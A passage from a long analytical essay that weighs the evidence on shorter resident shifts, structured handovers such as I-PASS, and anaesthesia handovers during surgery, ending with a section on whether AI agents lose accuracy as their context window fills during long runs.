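The first version of the analysis suggests that short shifts nearly halve serious errors once workload is equal, while the last suggests that they still increase errors by about a third. Because regrouping one variable reverses the result, the analysis can't settle the question. The authors call it exploratory.

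The instability arises because ROSTERS recorded one average workload for each hospital under each schedule, only twelve values in all. The model had to use them to separate the effect of workload from the effects of the schedule, the period and the six hospitals. Workload generally rose when shifts got shorter, so the data contained little information for separating the effects of workload and schedule. The effect of the schedule also appeared to depend on the workload, so a single adjusted figure may not mean much anyway.

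ROSTERS calls workload a potential confounder, a factor that differs between the groups and independently affects the outcome. That is right if the question is what short shifts would do with enough staff. But if a hospital plans to shorten shifts without hiring, the extra patients per doctor are a consequence of the plan, so the unadjusted result is the relevant one. The 2004 and 2020 trials are therefore less contradictory than they look, because shorter shifts reduced errors in 2004, when a doctor was added, and increased them in ROSTERS, when each doctor had more patients.

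The 2011 rule resembled ROSTERS more than the 2004 trial in this respect, because the ACGME imposed the 16-hour limit without firmly limiting workload or funding more staff. The National Academy of Medicine had advised against cutting hours without such funding. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) describes an Israeli pilot, begun in 2023, with shifts of 19 to 21 hours in selected departments. Some hospitals reportedly went back to 24 hours because they lacked staff and money.

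### What a later review adds

Daitch and colleagues reviewed 108 studies published up to January 2024, including eight randomised trials. In the trials alone, they found that shorter shifts had no significant effect on 30-day mortality (pooled relative risk 1.02, 95% interval 1.00 to 1.05). In the wider set of studies, shift limits of 16 hours or less were associated with lower mortality (odds ratio 0.84, interval 0.79 to 0.89).

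The second figure deserves little weight. Most of the studies were observational, and many compared the years before and after a reform, when treatment may have improved for other reasons. The reviewers rated 95% of the observational studies, and seven of the eight trials, at high risk of bias. When they left out studies longer than five years, the benefit in non-surgical specialties disappeared (odds ratio 1.00, 0.96 to 1.05).

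The review also has faults. It cites a ROSTERS paper on alertness among studies that point to fewer serious errors with shorter shifts, although the main ROSTERS result was an increase in serious errors. Four of its references look like placeholders, including one by "Smith J, Doe A". It is still a useful guide to the literature, but it reports no new trial that would settle the disagreement.

The evidence that shorter shifts help the doctors themselves is somewhat better. Daitch and colleagues cite a study by Weaver and colleagues in which, after the 2011 rule, interns' car crashes fell by 24% and their injuries from needles and other sharp instruments by more than 40%. A hospital might reasonably shorten shifts for this reason even if its patients did no better.

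### What the trials reveal about handovers

None of the four trials isolated the effect of handovers. A shorter schedule changes fatigue, the number of handovers and often the workload together, and the investigators observed only the combined result. This gives one equation with three unknowns in the formula, so an increase in errors could come from a large c, a rise in a, or both.

The 2004 trial puts a rough limit on c. Handovers increased while the extra doctor kept workload steady, and errors fell. In that unit, the additional handovers must have caused fewer errors than the reduction in fatigue prevented. They may still have caused some errors, and we can't tell from the result how many each one caused.

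ROSTERS provides weaker evidence in the same direction. The number of patients handed over each evening rose at all six hospitals, but safety worsened at only three and improved greatly at one. Landrigan and his co-authors conclude that the increase in handovers is unlikely to explain the overall result. They also compared the hospitals' handover procedures and found no obvious link to the changes in errors.

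I would not go further than "unlikely".

The schedules in ROSTERS differed less in their handovers than in their hours. Even on the long schedule, most patients changed doctors every evening; only those whose daytime doctor was staying overnight did not. Handovers may also do more harm when everyone is busy. A resident with nine patients has more to explain in the evening and more to absorb in the morning, so worse handovers could have caused some of the harm that the investigators attribute to workload. The three hospitals that got worse had the busiest residents, which is consistent with this explanation.

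Residents themselves favour fewer handovers. In FIRST, those under flexible rules were less likely to think that the rules harmed continuity of care and several aspects of patient safety. In a smaller internal medicine trial by Desai and colleagues, described by Daitch and colleagues, a schedule that met the 2011 limits led to more handovers and a decline in the perceived quality of care. These opinions are evidence that doctors find handovers a nuisance, but they are poor evidence about errors, because doctors often can't tell what a handover left out.

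To measure c, researchers have to either change the handover while keeping shifts the same, as hospitals did with the I-PASS handover programme, or randomly assign patients to have a handover or not, as a trial in anaesthesia did.

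## The I-PASS programme: what a structured hospital handover changed

I-PASS is a structured way for hospital doctors to hand over patients. Its developers tested it by changing the handover but not the length of shifts, so their results are evidence about c, the number of errors each handover adds. Harvard Medical School credits the method to two paediatricians, Amy Starmer and Christopher Landrigan. They had noticed that residents learned standard formats for taking a patient's history and presenting a case, but none for the change of shift. Landrigan also led two of the trials of shift length.

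### Five elements and one patient

I-PASS stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. Suppose a nine-year-old boy had a burst appendix removed this morning, and the day doctor is handing him over for the night.

| Element | What the doctors might say | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | He is a "watcher", stable now but more likely than most to get worse | How closely to watch him |
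| Patient summary | Burst appendix removed this morning; on intravenous antibiotics; pulse 95; no food until the surgeon has visited | His present state and a standing restriction |
| Action list | Look up the blood test due at eight; examine his abdomen at ten | Open items |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | A slight fever is likely. If his pulse passes 130, then take blood for culture and call the surgeon | Expectations and an "if this, then that" plan |
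| Synthesis by the receiver | The night doctor sums up but gives the pulse limit as 150, and the day doctor corrects it | A check on understanding |

The contingency plan lets the doctor who knows the boy decide in the evening what a colleague should do at three in the morning. In the synthesis, the colleague repeats back what they were told, so this step won't reveal a ban on food that the day doctor forgot to mention.

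I-PASS has no heading for standing restrictions. The developers' written version does list two common ones, allergies and whether to resuscitate the patient. But a temporary ban on food has no fixed place, so the day doctor has to remember to include it.

Doctors without training tend to leave out the last two elements. Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, studied 30 doctors in Geneva in a simulated Friday evening handover. Nearly three-quarters of what the doctors passed on was patient summary. In 54% of the handovers they gave, they did not anticipate any problem, although a panel of senior doctors had thought this essential for only five of the eight cases. When they received a handover, all 30 asked questions, but only one summarised the information, and for only one patient. Supervisors' handovers were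 no more complete than residents', although supervisors had an average of six and a half more years of experience.

### Training, observation and posters

The mnemonic was one part of the programme. Residents attended a two-hour workshop on teamwork and handover technique, practised for an hour with role-play and simulation, and could also study a computer module on their own. Senior doctors learned to observe handovers and give feedback with a standard form. Each hospital also ran a campaign, with a logo and posters, to change habits and keep the programme going. Doctors had to hand over every patient in speech and in writing, and most hospitals built the I-PASS headings into their electronic records.

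An earlier version of the programme, used at one hospital, had a different mnemonic and moved the handover to a quiet, private room. *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions*, a systematic review by McCarthy, Motala and colleagues (2025), reports that errors there fell from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions.

### The nine-hospital study

Starmer, Landrigan and their colleagues then introduced I-PASS in nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada, and published the results in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). At each hospital they measured errors for six months, spent the next six months introducing I-PASS, and measured errors again in the same six months a year later.

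A research nurse at each hospital looked for errors by reviewing all records and orders on the unit five days a week, collecting incident reports, and asking nurses and residents. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it happened before or after the change. They counted preventable failures in care as medical errors, and injuries caused by those failures as preventable adverse events.

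| Per 100 admissions | Before (5,516 admissions) | After (5,224 admissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%. The time doctors spent on handovers barely changed, from 2.4 minutes per patient to 2.5. Observers who followed residents for 8,128 hours also found no significant change in the time residents spent with patients or at the computer.

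The hospitals differed a great deal:

| Hospital | Errors per 100 admissions, before | After | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 29.8 | <0.001 |
| 2 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 56.3 | 39.8 | <0.001 |
| 4 | 16.2 | 9.5 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 22.1 | 26.0 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 14.4 | 10.3 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 19.0 | 20.2 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 16.6 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 10.8 | 7.9 | 0.05 |

Hospitals 1 and 3, which had by far the highest rates at the start, account for about two-thirds of the errors avoided. Without them, the overall rate fell by only 13%, from 17.3 to 15.1. But the result does not depend entirely on those two, because the average fall is 25% if each hospital counts equally, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 39%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but something other than the handovers could also have changed.

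### Did the handovers cause the fall?

The study did not assign hospitals to I-PASS at random and compared each hospital only with its own past, so anything else that changed over the same year could have affected the result. For example, the ACGME introduced a 16-hour limit on interns' shifts in 2011, the year the study began, and at American hospitals that joined early, the limit may have come into force between the two measurements. Hospitals joined in three waves, so the study could in principle have compared hospitals still waiting with hospitals that had begun, but it did not report that comparison.

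The I-PASS researchers' main argument for a causal effect is that handovers improved at the same time as safety. Contingency plans became more common in the written notes of all nine hospitals, and so did read-back in the spoken handovers. But errors fell significantly at only six hospitals, and the researchers could not explain the other three. If better handovers were the whole cause, we would expect a closer match between the improvements in handovers and the falls in errors.

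The I-PASS researchers also point out that the rate of non-preventable adverse events did not change. These are harms from treatment that involve no mistake, such as an unpredictable drug reaction. A better handover shouldn't affect them, but the recorded rate would have fallen if the nurses had simply become less thorough. The argument is sensible, but the numbers are small. The published rates imply about 165 such events before and 146 after, which is compatible with a true fall of up to a quarter.

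The nurses who collected the reports knew which period they were in. The doctors who classified the incidents didn't know the period, but they could only judge what the nurses had found. The types of error that fell also raise some doubt. Medication errors, about half the total at the start, hardly changed. More than half of the overall fall came from two other categories. Errors in taking a history or examining a patient went from 43 to none, which seems implausible. "Other and multifactorial" errors went from 239 to 106, but that category is too vague to connect with handovers.

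I-PASS probably did reduce errors at most of these hospitals, though perhaps by less than 23%. If it caused the whole fall, we can roughly estimate its effect on c. Patients stayed nearly five days on average. If they changed doctors twice a day, every 100 admissions involved about 970 patient handovers. Errors fell by 5.7 per 100 admissions, or about one for every 170 patient handovers. A doctor handed over about 11 patients at a time, so I-PASS would have prevented one error in every 15 or 16 changes of shift. The original c must have been at least that large, since a better handover can only remove errors that handovers cause.

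The paper acknowledges that the study could not establish which parts of the programme mattered. The improvement might have come from the mnemonic, from senior doctors watching, or from a year of talking about handovers, so the study is not a test of read-back on its own. McCarthy and colleagues describe a German trial of a tablet checklist that included read-back, in seven intensive care wards with 1,038 admissions. The trial found no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or readmissions, but the doctors had received only brief instructions, and read-back was again one item among several. The best direct evidence for read-back is still the laboratory work HSE relied on, which used small groups.

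### Thirty-two hospitals and a monthly survey

The follow-up study was larger and included adult patients as well as children. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) reports on 32 hospitals that adopted I-PASS between 2015 and 2017. The researchers had chosen them from 80 applicants, partly because they had strong teams and supportive managers. Outside mentors held monthly calls with each hospital and visited it once.

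Major harms fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per resident per year, and minor harms from 17.5 to 9.3, both reductions of 47%. The researchers surveyed residents each month, asking how many of their recent patients had been harmed because of a problematic handover, whereas in the 2014 study nurses searched the records for errors. The residents decided both whether a patient had been harmed and whether the handover was to blame, though Starmer and colleagues call the survey "systematic surveillance". Harvard Medical School's description of the result as a fall of nearly half in "adverse medical events" is therefore misleading.

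Those residents had just been trained in a new method and told that it would make handovers safer. Some may have become less inclined to blame a handover, while others may have become better at noticing bad ones. ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) reports a response rate of 58.6%. The 47% figure shows that residents had more confidence in their handovers, and it may well reflect a real reduction in harm, but it can't be compared with the 30% figure from 2014.

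The evidence on the handovers themselves is more direct, because senior doctors observed them. The share of spoken handovers that usually or always included all five elements rose from 20% to 66%, and the share with a good summary by the receiver rose from 31% to 83%. However, the observers were local champions of I-PASS and knew the hospital had adopted it. Several authors, including Starmer and Landrigan, own shares in a company that sells I-PASS training. The researchers designed the study before the company existed, and statisticians with no link to the company analysed the data.

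### Better handovers, same outcomes

McCarthy and colleagues found only two randomised trials of I-PASS in hospital units, and neither showed a significant benefit to patients. One, in eight American adult intensive care units, compared length of stay, time on a ventilator and the need to put a breathing tube back in. As the reviewers say, these measures are insensitive, because they depend on many things besides the handover.

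That explanation doesn't work for the other trial, which covered 1,465 patients in six Argentine paediatric intensive care units and measured preventable adverse events directly. The rate was 60.4 per 1,000 hospital days both with and without I-PASS. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, but it is the closest thing to a randomised test of the 2014 result, which it did not reproduce.

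Other studies have also found better handovers but unchanged outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) adapted the written form for two trauma centres and reported the results in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*. Eighteen months later, eight of nine elements were still more common than before, but readmissions, infections, blood clots and delirium had not changed significantly among nearly 2,000 patients. They suggest that the study was too small and that the programme may not have been comprehensive enough.

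Tam, Nijjar and colleagues (2018), in *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward*, randomised 18 medical teams in Vancouver to their usual practice or to a 45-minute lesson in a similar method. The trained teams handed over about a third more patients. Reviewers who did not know which team a patient belonged to found errors in 4.8% of the patients handed over by trained teams and 4.1% of the others. There were only 20 errors in all, so the result is compatible with the training halving the risk or more than doubling it.

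McCarthy and colleagues nevertheless rate the evidence that I-PASS reduces errors as moderately certain. They raised the rating from low partly because the theory is strong and because similar measures have worked in fields like air travel. The second reason is weak for handovers, because the FAA's repeated efforts to improve controllers' briefings had no published evaluation. The reviewers also note that nearly all the evidence of benefit comes from the developers. The evidence suggests that I-PASS reliably changes what doctors say and write, and that its effect on patients is plausible but unconfirmed outside the developers' own studies.

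### Whether doctors keep using it

Even with monthly coaching, doctors did not regularly include all five elements in about a third of the spoken handovers at the 32 hospitals. The researchers stopped measuring a year after each hospital began. Harvard Medical School reports that the hospitals were still using I-PASS a year after the study, but gives no figures for how fully they followed it.

The orthopaedic surgeons kept up their written form with a good deal of effort. The head of department endorsed it, organisers sent reminders, and anyone who skipped it got a polite email. Contingency plans still became less common over time, perhaps because most of the patients were stable and the doctors saw little to plan for. Stenquist and colleagues also checked only whether each element was present, not whether it was accurate. (The designers of an AI relay could make software reject any handover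 note with an empty heading, which would secure adherence of this kind without making the note true.)

*I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Atlanta in which senior doctors and other clinicians used the written form without the full training programme. The clinicians used it 45% of the time and dropped it when the project ended, although 79% of those surveyed had been satisfied with handovers during it. In interviews, they complained of having to fill in the form for every patient, even those who were doing well, and suspected that the night staff did not read it. A night doctor covering about 100 patients mainly wanted to know which few to worry about. Many clinicians preferred to message colleagues about those patients through the electronic record, partly because the recipient could confirm the message.

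These clinicians had kept the part of I-PASS they found useful, a warning about the sickest patients with some form of acknowledgement. This may be a reasonable way to save time on a crowded ward, but it relies on the day doctor to predict which patients will get worse.

Few studies follow doctors long enough to find out which effects of the training last. *Impact of I-PASS handover training on compliance and communication quality*, a recent audit at a teaching hospital, measured compliance again about a week after the training, with 13 respondents.

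## Handing over an anaesthetised patient: observational studies against a trial

The I-PASS studies compared one way of handing over with another. They could not compare handover with no handover, because ward patients stay for days and no doctor can stay that long. An operation ends after a few hours, so one anaesthetist can stay for all of it. Researchers can therefore compare patients whose anaesthetist changed during the operation with patients who had the same one throughout, and can even assign handovers at random.

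Anaesthesia is also a clean test of handovers because each transfer concerns a single patient and happens at a definite moment, nearly always face to face. The anaesthetist keeps the patient unconscious, breathing and stable, and watches the monitors until the surgeon has finished. Researchers distinguish a complete handover, in which a replacement finishes the case, from a break after which the first anaesthetist returns.

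Anaesthetists used to assume that these handovers did no harm. In Lawson Research's *Handover of anesthesia care associated with adverse patient outcomes*, a Dr Jones, who worked on a large Ontario study of the question, says his colleagues thought of handovers as "care neutral" provided they passed on enough information.

### The Ontario studies

The Ontario study, published in 2018, covered 313,066 adults who had major surgery between 2009 and 2015. Replacement anaesthetists in Ontario claim their fee with a special billing code, which the researchers used to find 5,941 operations (1.9%) with a complete handover. Within 30 days, 44% of the handover patients had died, returned to hospital or suffered a major complication, compared with 29% of the other patients.

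The two groups differed in many ways before any handover took place, so the researchers weighted the patients to make the groups alike. They estimated each patient's probability p of having a handover from age, illnesses, hospital, and the type, urgency and length of the operation. Each patient then counted as

1/p patients if there was a handover, and 1/(1 − p) if there was not

A patient who was handed over despite having only a 2% chance of a handover therefore counted as 50 patients, to represent the many similar patients whose anaesthetist stayed. After weighting, the rate of bad outcomes was 35.9% with a handover and 29.1% without, a difference of 6.8 percentage points (95% interval 4.5 to 9.1). If the handovers caused this difference, about one in 15 led to a bad outcome that the patient would otherwise have avoided.

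*Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality* (Sun, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used the same billing code and a similar method to study 102,156 heart operations in Ontario, of which 1,926 had a complete handover. The hazard ratio, which compares the death rate of handover patients with that of the other patients, was 1.89 over 30 days (95% interval 1.41 to 2.54) and 1.66 over a year (1.31 to 2.12). Handover patients also stayed longer in intensive care. They were not significantly more likely to have a severe stroke, new heart failure or one of several other lasting complications, which is a little odd if handovers nearly doubled the death rate.

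### HandiCAP

*Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (2022) reports the results of HandiCAP, a randomised trial at 12 German centres. Between June 2019 and June 2021, the centres enrolled patients due to have major surgery expected to last at least two hours. Nearly all had a severe underlying illness. The investigators assigned 908 patients to a complete handover and 909 to none, and 1,772 completed the trial. Anaesthesia typically lasted about four and a half hours, and the first handover came after about two hours and 24 minutes.

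Within 30 days, 30% of patients in the handover group and 33% in the other group had died, been readmitted or had a serious complication. The table compares the trial with the adjusted results from Ontario in 2018. Figures are in percentage points, with 95% intervals, and a plus sign means outcomes were worse with a handover.

| Outcome within 30 days | Ontario, 2018 | HandiCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three below | +6.8 (4.5 to 9.1) | −2.5 (−6.8 to 1.9) |
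| Death | +1.2 (0.5 to 2.0) | −1.3 (−2.8 to 0.2) |
| Readmission | +1.2 (−0.3 to 2.7) | −2.7 (−5.9 to 0.6) |
| Serious complication | +5.8 (3.6 to 7.9) | +0.3 (−3.6 to 4.1) |

For the combined outcome, the trial rules out a harm of more than 1.9 percentage points by the usual statistical standard, or about one extra bad outcome in 53 handovers. That is far fewer than the one in 15 from Ontario, and the two confidence intervals do not overlap. A smaller harm or a benefit remains possible.

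None of the centres used a standard handover protocol, so an unusually good procedure can't explain the result. However, the investigators did tell anaesthetists what information to pass on, though not how to do it, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' summary of Melanie Meersch-Dini's talk on the trial.

### How difficult operations could create the Ontario result

Confounding is the most likely reason for the disagreement. Long and difficult operations are more likely to run past the end of a shift, and they are also more likely to go badly no matter who is giving the anaesthetic.

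To see how large the effect can be, suppose a hospital does 10,000 operations, 8,000 straightforward and 2,000 difficult. A quarter of the straightforward operations and half of the difficult ones have a bad outcome, with or without a handover. Anaesthetists hand over 1% of the straightforward cases and 10% of the difficult ones.

| | Handover | Bad outcomes | No handover | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
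| Straightforward | 80 | 20 | 7,920 | 1,980 |
| Difficult | 200 | 100 | 1,800 | 900 |
| All | 280 | 120 (43%) | 9,720 | 2,880 (30%) |

The handovers in this example harm nobody, yet the totals nearly match the unadjusted Ontario figures. Someone who knew which operations were difficult could compare operations of equal difficulty, and the difference would disappear. If the records capture only part of the difficulty, some of the difference will remain after adjustment.

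The real groups in Ontario differed in this way. Operations with a handover took a median of 275 minutes, compared with 180 for the others, and 42% were urgent, compared with 27%. Adjusting for these and other recorded factors removed about half of the original gap. We don't know how much of the other half comes from unrecorded factors.

Length of operation is especially hard to adjust for, because it partly depends on how the surgery goes. Suppose an operation planned for three hours takes five because the patient bleeds heavily. The bleeding pushes the case past the end of the shift and also makes complications more likely. Weighting by length matches this patient with people whose operations were expected to take five hours and may have gone smoothly. The billing records gave neither the time of the handover nor the reason for it, so the researchers could not separate these cases.

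The types of complication in the 2018 study also suggest confounding. After adjustment, handover patients were 2.4 times as likely to need an unplanned return to the operating room, 2.1 times as likely to bleed and 1.85 times as likely to have a wound reopen. These are mainly problems of the surgery, though an anaesthetist has some influence on bleeding. The rates of cardiac arrest and acute kidney injury, which depend more on the anaesthetist, did not differ significantly, but both were rare.

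We can also ask how strong a hidden factor would have to be to produce the whole adjusted result. If RR is the ratio of the two risks, a standard formula gives the minimum strength as

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the 2018 study, RR is 35.9/29.1, or 1.23, and the formula gives about 1.8. A hidden problem that was 1.8 times as common among handover patients, and made a bad outcome 1.8 times as likely, would be enough to explain the difference. That seems quite possible. For the 30-day deaths after heart surgery, the same calculation gives 3.2, which is harder to believe. But the hazard ratio behind that figure was sensitive to the method, and was 1.50 when Sun and colleagues used ordinary regression instead of weighting.

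They also found that handovers were associated with more deaths only in operations that began during the regular working day. Perhaps many of those handovers happened because a daytime case had overrun, or perhaps the evening staff received less information about cases planned that morning. We can't tell from this finding which explanation is right.

### Other hospitals' records

Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, reviewed 14 studies, of which HandiCAP was the only randomised trial. Four of the others concerned heart surgery:

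| Heart operations studied | Share with a handover | Ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 102,156 in Ontario | 1.9% | 1.89 (1.41 to 2.54) |
| 14,421 at one Ontario hospital | 6.7% | 1.43 (1.01 to 2.01) |
| 103,102 in the United States | 8.5% | 1.16 (1.01 to 1.32) |
| 5,937 in the United States | 18% (a single handover) | 1.15 (0.79 to 1.67) |

Across the four studies, the link with death is weaker where handovers are more common. Confounding could produce this pattern. If anaesthetists hand over only one heart operation in 50, those patients are probably unusual, whereas patients handed over in a hospital that does it routinely are more typical. Hospitals that hand over often may also have become better at it. I would not put much weight on a pattern from four studies, particularly as it doesn't hold for other surgery. Two large American studies of other surgery, with handover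 rates of 7% to 8%, found no link, while a small study of colorectal surgery, where more than 40% of patients had a handover, found a ratio of 1.44.

The rest of the literature is also divided. *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care* reports that each additional handover raised the risk of death or major complications by 8%. The effect was much the same for senior anaesthetists, residents and nurse anaesthetists. *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications* found no significant effect and warns that the length of an operation is linked to both handovers and bad outcomes.

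Zou and colleagues combined eight of the studies and concluded that handovers raise the risk of death or complications by 44%. This figure is unreliable. They call it adjusted, but the main adjusted ratio was below 1.1 in six of the eight studies and above 1.44 in none, so the average of these ratios can't be 1.44. Presumably they pooled raw counts, which would undo the original studies' adjustments. They also list both Ontario studies as single-hospital studies, when both covered the province.

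### What the trial could have missed

HandiCAP is better evidence about cause than any of these studies, but it tested handovers in fairly favourable conditions. The investigators assigned the handovers in advance and, according to ESAIC, the European society for anaesthesiology and intensive care, the supervising anaesthetist knew that the patient was in the study, although the anaesthetist in the room did not. A supervisor who knows a handover is coming may choose a quiet moment for it. The trial also included no surgery at night or at weekends, when staff are more tired and a handover may come in the middle of an emergency.

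In Germany, a senior anaesthetist is responsible for three or four operating rooms, and each room has another anaesthetist. This supervisor may also have protected patients, because they could still know the patient and the plan after the anaesthetist in the room left. In Ontario, a single physician usually looks after the patient directly, so a complete handover there loses more knowledge of the case.

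An anaesthetised patient can't tell the newcomer about an allergy or a pain that began an hour ago. The monitors continuously display pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level, so the newcomer can see the patient's current condition even after a poor briefing, but the monitors don't show plans or restrictions.

*Tacit Handover, Overt Mishap* (Cooper and Kamdar, 2010) describes a case in which a restriction got lost in a handover. An anaesthetist had tried to pull a soft drain out of a patient's spine, but it only stretched. He and a neurosurgeon agreed that nobody should try again unless the patient was under general anaesthetic, and both wrote this in the chart. All five anaesthetists on duty the next morning knew the plan. But the case slipped to the end of the day, when a colleague arrived for the night and offered to take it. The head anaesthetist knew she had experience with these drains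 and just said yes. The colleague did not read the chart, pulled on the drain while the patient was awake, and broke it. The neurosurgeon had to operate to remove the piece left inside, though the patient suffered no major harm. A trial confined to planned daytime handovers during surgery would hardly ever include a case like this.

HandiCAP was also too small to measure any effect on deaths precisely. Of the 49 patients who died, 19 were in the handover group. Even if handovers raised mortality from 2.7% to 3.9%, as the adjusted Ontario figures suggest, a trial of this size would have had only about a 30% chance of finding a significant difference. The result still counts against an effect that large, because fewer patients died in the handover group. But it can't exclude an increase of 0.2 percentage points, or two extra deaths per 1,000 handovers.

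The comparison also combines any harm from the handover with any benefit from a fresher anaesthetist. That benefit was probably small here, because most of the anaesthetists who stayed were on the case for less than six hours. So the trial comes fairly close to measuring c, the number of errors each handover adds in the shift-length formula, although it counted patients' outcomes instead of errors. c seems to be small for planned daytime handovers. The Ontario estimates probably reflect mostly confounding, but they cover emergencies and evenings, for which the trial has no data.

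### The newcomer as a check on the predecessor

A handover can also remove errors. Jeffrey Cooper and his colleagues noticed this in the 1970s and 1980s, when they interviewed anaesthetists about critical incidents, meaning human errors and equipment failures that harmed a patient or could have. Cooper and Kamdar recall that the profession then expected an anaesthetist to stay for the whole operation.

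By 1982 the team had 1,089 reports of preventable incidents. A relieving anaesthetist was involved in 96 of them (9%) and discovered an error or its cause in 28 (under 3% of all the incidents). Sun and colleagues mistakenly cite the 9% as the share of errors that relieving anaesthetists discovered. None of the reports described a relief that caused a bad outcome for the patient.

The exchange did cause some errors. Cooper and Kamdar mention wrong drugs or doses, failure to keep up the patient's blood volume, and switches to a technique unsafe for that patient. Drugs are a particular risk because anaesthetists have their own habits. If one dilutes a painkiller to an unusual strength, a colleague who uses the syringe may give several times the intended dose.

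The balance between the two effects seems to depend on the hospital. The team's first report, from 1978, drew on 47 interviews at one teaching hospital, where relief appeared to do more good than harm. But in early results from a second hospital, exchanges caused as many incidents as they helped staff discover or correct. The researchers suspected that staff at the two hospitals transferred responsibility differently, and thought relief might be good practice only if done carefully.

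These counts come from memory, and the researchers warned that they covered an unknown fraction of all incidents. People may well remember a colleague who walked in and spotted a disconnected breathing tube, but they are less likely to trace a wrong dose back to something nobody mentioned an hour earlier. As with accident reports, nobody counted the exchanges in which nothing happened. The interviews show that newcomers find errors, but not that they find more errors than the exchanges cause.

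A handover may catch errors as well as provide rest. Someone who has misread a situation for two hours tends to keep misreading it, and a colleague without the same assumptions may see the problem at once. In the shift-length formula, c is then the errors a handover causes minus the errors it catches. It could be zero or even negative, which is compatible with HandiCAP's results.

The newcomer can catch a predecessor's mistake only by examining the patient and equipment directly, instead of relying on the predecessor's account as the Buncefield supervisors did. Cooper and Kamdar recommend that the incoming anaesthetist assess the patient's current state and ask whether anything about the case is unusual. They also wonder whether the usual order should be reversed, so that the newcomer goes through a list and asks questions before the outgoing anaesthetist reports. An AI episode can likewise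 catch a mistake in its predecessor's notes only if it can access what the notes describe.

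## Whether AI agents lose track during a long continuous run

An anaesthetist who takes over partway through an operation is usually fresher than the colleague who leaves, but AI agents don't need rest. A language model's trained parameters stay fixed during a run, so it performs the same calculation at the thousandth step as at the first. Waiting eight hours for a sensor reading does not in itself harm an agent if its context window still holds the same text.

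In most runs, however, tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) accumulate in the context window, and performance can fall as the window fills. The closest AI equivalent of hours on duty is therefore the amount of text in the window. Clearing the window immediately returns the model to its starting condition, but leaves the agent with only the information about the job that somebody has saved for it.

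### Compounding errors and declining accuracy

Long jobs fail more often than short ones even if nothing deteriorates. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. It completes t steps without an error with probability pᵗ. At p = 0.99, that is 90% for 10 steps but only 37% for 100. The probability falls to one half at

t = ln 0.5 / ln p

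which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to show that a small gain in accuracy per step can make much longer jobs possible.

Air traffic controllers' errors clustered early partly because every spell on position included the first ten minutes. Similarly, agents fail at long jobs partly because those jobs have more steps at which they can fail. Researchers therefore have to measure an agent's accuracy at each step to find out whether it is getting worse.

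Sinha and colleagues did this with a deliberately dull task. They gave the model a dictionary that matched five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first addition right nearly every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, reached turn 15 without a mistake less than half the time. Accuracy at individual turns also fell as the run went on, even though a correct addition to a wrong total counted as correct.

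The researchers then rewrote the models' histories to find out why. Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length itself reduces accuracy. When the researchers inserted errors, accuracy fell further. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to follow mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models were just as susceptible to earlier errors, but "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were not affected by them. Sinha and colleagues point out that people usually get better at a task as they repeat it.

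### Why length might matter

One possible reason is that more text competes for the model's attention. To produce each new token, a model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (sum of exp(s) over all tokens)

Here s is a score for how relevant the token seems. Suppose exp(s) is 1,000 for one crucial token and 1 for every other token. The crucial token gets half the weight among 1,000 others, but only 1% among 99,000 others. Real models compute many sets of weights at once and can learn larger gaps between scores, so a long context does not necessarily dilute the crucial token's weight in this way.

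A different explanation is the distance between an early instruction and the current step. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested both ideas on models that are now old. It placed the facts for a problem at the beginning, the question at the end and irrelevant text in between. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2% lower than without the irrelevant text.

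Accuracy also fell when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler, so competition for attention can't be the whole explanation. It fell even when the facts came immediately before the question, so distance can't fully explain the drop either. The effect varied greatly. With 30,000 blank spaces as filler, GPT-4o's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 7 percentage points, while Gemini's rose by 6.

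Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), whose title has become a common name for the problem, reports similar declines in 18 models. The models had to find one sentence in irrelevant text, and they did worse as the text grew, especially when the question did not closely resemble the sentence. The sentence's position made no notable difference, which is further evidence against distance as the cause. Chroma sells technology for retrieving short passages, so it has an interest in showing that long inputs work badly, but Du and colleagues' results support the same conclusion.

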